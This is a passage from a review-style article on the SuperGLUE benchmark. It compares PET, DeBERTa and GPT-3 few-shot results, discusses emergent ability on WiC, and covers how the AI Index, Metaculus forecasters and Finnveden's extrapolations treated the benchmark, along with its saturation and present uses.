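
PET's results are not directly comparable with GPT-3's. PET changes the model's weights and produces a separate classifier for most tasks, so it does not show that a small model can learn a task from a prompt. It also uses unlabelled examples from the SuperGLUE training sets, which GPT-3 did not have. The two teams also did not use the same 32 labelled examples. Schick and Schütze calculated that their MultiRC examples would take up more than 10,000 tokens, about five times the size of GPT-3's context window, so OpenAI must have chosen or counted its examples differently.

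Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Schick and Schütze repeated the test on CB, RTE and MultiRC without unlabelled data, using the fine-tuned copies together instead of the final classifier. PET's average score rose from 66.6 to 68.0, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. Two other random draws of 32 examples gave 63.2 and 67.6, so PET fell behind GPT-3 in one of the three draws. On COPA, however, leaving out the final classifier lowered the score from 95 to 90.

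The choice of examples matters most for CB, which also accounts for 2.6 points of iPET's 3.6-point lead over GPT-3 on the test sets. But GPT-3 led iPET by five points on ReCoRD.

A test with XLNet compares the two ways of using examples more directly. With 32 examples in the prompt, XLNet scored 49.5 on RTE and 56.3 for accuracy on CB. When PET used the same examples to change the model's weights, it scored 60.4 and 88.7. Schick and Schütze could not get access to GPT-3, so they could not test whether PET's advantage also holds for much larger models.

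Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, removed the largest difference between the two approaches by giving DeBERTa the same prompts as GPT-3 and leaving its weights unchanged. DeBERTa normally fills in blanks rather than continuing a text, so he had to score each possible answer one token at a time. For each token, he hid it and the next two, then recorded the log-probability DeBERTa gave to the first hidden token. The sum of these log-probabilities was the answer's score. This method is slower than scoring an answer with GPT-3 but needs no extra training.

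With a few examples in the prompt, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa averaged 69.6, almost ten points more than the GPT-3 version of similar size. That comparison somewhat favours DeBERTa, because its pretraining used more than three times as much computation. With one example, DeBERTa scored 68.4, close to the full GPT-3's 68.9. A few examples raised the full GPT-3's score to 73.2 but helped DeBERTa much less.

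GPT-3's advantage on SuperGLUE therefore did not depend on left-to-right prediction. The comparison also depends on the benchmark, since Samuel found that DeBERTa did clearly worse than the GPT-3 version of similar size on translation and on factual questions without a source text.

### WiC and emergent abilities

None of these methods solved WiC. PET scored 50.7, iPET 49.3 and DeBERTa 50.8. ALBERT and DeBERTa both use the text on both sides of a word, so GPT-3's failure on WiC cannot be only because it processes text from left to right.

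Two years after GPT-3, Google's PaLM, a larger left-to-right model, beat chance on WiC with one example in the prompt. It did so at 540 billion parameters, after about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. Neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance at any size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses WiC as an example of an emergent ability, which it defines as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Brown and colleagues had suggested a large model that reads in both directions as a possible remedy, but a larger model of the same general kind as GPT-3 was enough to beat chance.

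The improvement was modest. Wei and colleagues show it only in a graph, but *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM's published scores for prompts with no examples. The largest PaLM scored 59.1 on WiC, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 47. The larger model's score is probably too high to be luck, but it is ten points below fine-tuned BERT-Large and about 21 below people.

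It is also unclear how sudden the change was. PaLM came in only three sizes, and the largest used almost nine times as much computation as the next, so a gradual rise between the two would look like a jump. Accuracy can also fail to show progress, because it changes only when the correct answer becomes the most probable one. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks from another benchmark, small models gave the correct answers more probability as they got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. They did not check this on WiC. They argue that the choice of metric does not fully explain such jumps, but they accept that better data or training can give smaller models the same ability.

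In the 2022 paper that lists PaLM's scores, an 8-billion-parameter model of PaLM's design scored 51.3 on WiC without examples and 75.2 after fine-tuning. Models of that size can therefore learn to make the distinctions WiC tests, given thousands of labelled examples, but some ability to make them from a prompt alone appeared at 540 billion parameters. The disputed answer key may be one reason doing so from a prompt is so hard, since a few examples give a model little evidence of where WiC's annotators draw the line between two senses of a word.

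## SuperGLUE in the AI Index and in forecasts of AI progress

Within three months of a model passing SuperGLUE's human baseline, the result reached policymakers and journalists through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The AI Index (2021) charted the SuperGLUE leaderboard and listed DeBERTa at 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8. It cautioned that the score was an average and did not mean that AI had passed people on every task. It also suggested that SuperGLUE might need harder tasks or a successor, as GLUE had.

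The caution was justified, because the DeBERTa ensemble that scored 90.3 trailed people on five of the eight tasks, as the single model did. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) lists the ensemble's results by task, and the gaps ranged from 0.4 points on RTE to 4.1 on WSC.

The same paper puts people back in first place with geometric and harmonic means. The order changes because these means include the two diagnostic sets, which don't count towards the benchmark score, not because of the type of average. The ensemble trailed people on those sets by about 10 and 6 points. Over the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa still leads on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1. With the diagnostic sets included, people lead even on the ordinary mean, by 89.4 to 88.3.

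### Later editions of the AI Index

SuperGLUE still had its own subsection in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, although the editors had begun to drop benchmarks that no longer showed much change. According to an interview in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, the team examined some 50 benchmarks for that edition and found minimal progress on most of them.

A year later, the AI Index's *Technical Performance* (2024) listed SuperGLUE with ImageNet, an image classification test, and SQuAD, a reading test, as benchmarks that models had saturated. The editors revised their selection of benchmarks that year because of saturation, so SuperGLUE probably lost its subsection then. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the only test under "Understanding" in the language section is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. SuperGLUE still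 appears as one of eleven lines in a chart that compares AI with people from 2012 to 2025.

The editors make this chart by dividing the best model's score each year by the human baseline. The DeBERTa ensemble scores 100.6% on this scale, and Vega v2, the leader in late 2022, scores 101.7%. A perfect SuperGLUE score would be 111%, and a program that always gives the most frequent answer would score about 53%. The method puts very different tests on one chart, but reaching the same height on two tests does not mean equal ability at both. Any flaw in SuperGLUE's human baseline also affects its line on the chart.

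### Four questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from its members and combines them into a community prediction. Four of its questions were about SuperGLUE. The community gave each range in the table a 50% chance of containing the actual outcome.

| Question | Open for forecasts | Forecasters | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a single model score at least 90 by May 2020? | August to December 2019 | 74 | 85% | No |
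| When will a model reach the human baseline? | August to November 2020 | 37 | 11 March 2021 (26 December 2020 to 28 June 2021) | 30 December 2020 |
| What will the top score be on 14 June 2021? | December 2020 to February 2021 | 71 | 90.46 (90.3 to 90.79) | 90.4 |
| How many parameters does superhuman few-shot performance need? | September 2020 to December 2021 | 32 | 107 billion (25 to 627 billion) | Unresolved in July 2025 |

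The 85% forecast in Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score …* (2019) was understandable because top scores were climbing quickly in 2019. They then stalled just below the human baseline until the last days of 2020. When a single DeBERTa model passed that baseline, its score of 89.9 was still too low for this question. One miss does not show that the forecasters were overconfident, since events with an 85% chance should not happen about one time in seven.

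Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline on SuperGLUE?*, asked for a date instead. The median forecast was 71 days too late, and the actual date fell only four days inside Metaculus's range. By then T5 was within a point of the baseline, so forecasters mainly had to guess when a team would submit a slightly better system.

The prediction in Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020) was almost exact, but it was the easiest to make because the question stayed open for more than five weeks after the ensemble had reached 90.3. Forecasters only had to expect that the top score would barely change in the next four months.

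The median forecast for Metaculus' 2020 question *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* was well below GPT-3's 175 billion, although GPT-3 had scored 18 points below the human baseline on SuperGLUE. The forecasters evidently expected better methods to matter more than size. Schick and Schütze's result with a 223-million-parameter model supported this expectation, but their method changes the model's weights, and the answer could differ by a factor of hundreds depending on whether such a method counts as "few-shot".

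The record therefore contains one miss, one roughly correct date, one nearly settled question and one open question. The forecasters expected progress too soon in 2019 and slightly too late in 2020. With so few questions, all about the same leaderboard, we can't judge how well the community forecasts AI progress.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) tried to forecast scores from a trend instead of collecting opinions. He used the few-shot results of GPT-3's eight sizes on SuperGLUE and ten other categories of test. He wanted to estimate when AI might become transformative, for example by doing most economically important tasks more cheaply than people.

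He first rescaled each score $s$ so that 0 meant chance, or always giving the most common answer, and 1 meant the highest score he thought possible:

$$r = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

When a benchmark had a human score, he assumed a maximum about 5% above it. With a floor of 47.7 and a maximum of about 95, GPT-3's development score of 73.2 on SuperGLUE becomes 0.54. On the AI Index's scale, the same score would be 82% of the human baseline, which makes GPT-3 look much closer to human performance.

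Finnveden then plotted the rescaled scores against prediction loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. He used loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend based on size would understate the benefit of scaling up efficiently.

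To connect loss with larger models, he used a formula that OpenAI had fitted to earlier training runs:

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are constants. The loss $L$ falls as either $N$ or $D$ increases. Finnveden extended the benchmark trends to lower losses with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and considered the S-curves the better middle estimate because progress should slow near the maximum. He guessed that getting close to the maximum across the tests would probably take 100,000 to a million times more training computation.

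*Predictions for GPT-N*, another extrapolation from the same results, judged that SuperGLUE's average was rising linearly with model size, but found that scores on CB, ReCoRD and WiC were levelling off. GPT-3 had little room to improve on ReCoRD, where it was already close to the human score, but on WiC it still scored no better than chance. PaLM later beat chance on WiC, so the flat trend up to GPT-3's size predicted later results poorly.

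Finnveden added PaLM's results in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. PaLM did better on SuperGLUE than the curve fitted to GPT-3 predicted, but fell below the curves on filling in missing text, Winograd-style pronoun puzzles and factual questions. Its average over all categories was right on trend. Finnveden gave this average little weight because his choice of categories and maximum scores was partly arbitrary. It was also arguably a little disappointing, since two years of better training methods should have lifted PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3.

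In 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and switched to a newer formula for the loss, from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which predicts faster progress for the same computation. PaLM 2 was again above trend on SuperGLUE, although he had to estimate its training computation from a leak. He had no SuperGLUE results for GPT-4, because OpenAI had published results on only four of the tests he followed, and none was a SuperGLUE task. GPT-4's average on those four was on trend.

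In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), the research institute Epoch AI tested this kind of forecast more systematically on MMLU and BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Its researchers gathered results from 36 models, fitted curves to the weaker ones and checked the predictions against the stronger ones. Their predictions of average scores for models with ten times more computation were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-bench tasks, the full paper gives an average error of 18 points. More than half of the task predictions were within 10 points, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of that average.

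These results support Finnveden's use of averages, but averaging should help less on SuperGLUE than on BIG-bench because SuperGLUE has only eight tasks, some of them very small. Epoch AI also found that forecasts work poorly when all the available models still score low, as they did on WiC.

### What a score near the ceiling means

Even a correct forecast of a SuperGLUE score leaves open what the score implies. In the discussion of Finnveden's 2020 post, a language researcher who had worked on GLUE pointed out that fine-tuned T5 was already near human level on SuperGLUE but was nowhere near transformative. The researcher concluded that T5 had probably reached the limit of the test.

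On this view, the human baseline partly measures how often people disagree when instructions leave the right answer open. A model can match it by making reasonable guesses on the disputed items, and beyond that point scores do not distinguish better models from worse ones. The researcher gave as a precedent the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Programs eventually made fewer errors on it than the annotators were thought to have made, but they did not gain a general command of grammar.

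SuperGLUE's task format is another limit. The answers are short and mostly chosen from a few options, whereas a customer service agent has to take the right actions in a company's software over a whole conversation.

Finnveden agreed that high scores would not be enough to automate whole jobs. He defended the forecasts by distinguishing fine-tuning from few-shot learning. A fine-tuned model can rely on patterns that occur in only one dataset, and his original post had said that human-level results from fine-tuning would not impress him much. He would be much more impressed by a single model that reached human level on almost all the benchmarks with at most 100 examples of each. Such a model would have to use methods that work across many tasks, and those methods would probably work on new tasks too. He added that the date would also matter, because reaching this point in 2022 would suggest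 much faster progress than reaching it in 2032.

The researcher was not convinced, because a few examples cannot fully specify a task, and a language model might fill the gaps differently than a person would.

T5 is a good counterexample to the idea that a high fine-tuned score is a sign of transformative AI, but it does not refute Finnveden's argument about few-shot learning. That argument is strongest when scores are well below the ceiling. Near a score of 90, few-shot and fine-tuned models are both graded against the same disputed answers, so further gains reveal little about either.

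### Saturation as an argument for harder tests

Wang and colleagues justified SuperGLUE by arguing that GLUE left "limited headroom for further research", and others soon said the same of SuperGLUE. In September 2020, before any model had passed the human baseline, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU and pointed out that models had almost reached human level on SuperGLUE in about a year. They argued that models were still well below people in language understanding as a whole, so existing tests must not be measuring all of it. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

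The 2022 paper introducing BIG-bench used SuperGLUE as an example of how quickly a language benchmark can stop being useful. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) described a consensus that scores above the human baseline showed the limits of the benchmarks, not that machines had achieved general language understanding.

On early benchmarks, the time models took to pass people did not shrink with each new test. According to the AI Index, models took 25 months on the first version of SQuAD and ten months on its harder successor. They took a little over a year on GLUE and about 20 months on the harder SuperGLUE. These times depend not only on how fast models improved but also on how strong the human baseline was and how far below it models started.

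Recent evidence that benchmarks have short lifespans is stronger. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. It also reports that models now take only months to saturate some tests whose designers expected them to last for years.

Harder questions alone may not produce a better test. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl repeat Bowman's earlier warning against choosing examples because current models fail on them. They want benchmarks to measure the intended ability, have reliable labels, include enough items to detect small improvements and discourage socially biased systems. SuperGLUE has clear problems with labels and size, since the labels in WiC and MultiRC are disputed and WSC has only 146 test items. In *What's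 the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues add that a leaderboard score reveals little about how a system reaches its answers and does nothing to encourage systems that can explain them.

Newer benchmarks have label problems too. The 2026 AI Index reports invalid-question rates ranging from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which suggests that they are shares of the 50 questions in each set most suspected of being invalid. If so, the error rate for GSM8K as a whole could be far below 42%.

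METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to avoid a fixed maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates models by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the models can complete with a 50% success rate. This scale has no maximum, but evaluators have to keep building longer tasks as models improve.

### Present uses

SuperGLUE can no longer rank the strongest models, but researchers still use it, mainly to compare training methods and smaller models, which still have room to improve. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) lists it among the most widely used benchmarks, directly after MMLU. The published scores of older models make comparisons easy, as in Samuel's 2024 experiment with DeBERTa and GPT-3. BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, includes the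 SuperGLUE tasks BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE and WSC in its evaluation. Developers also report scores on single tasks, as Google has done with BoolQ for its small open Gemma models.
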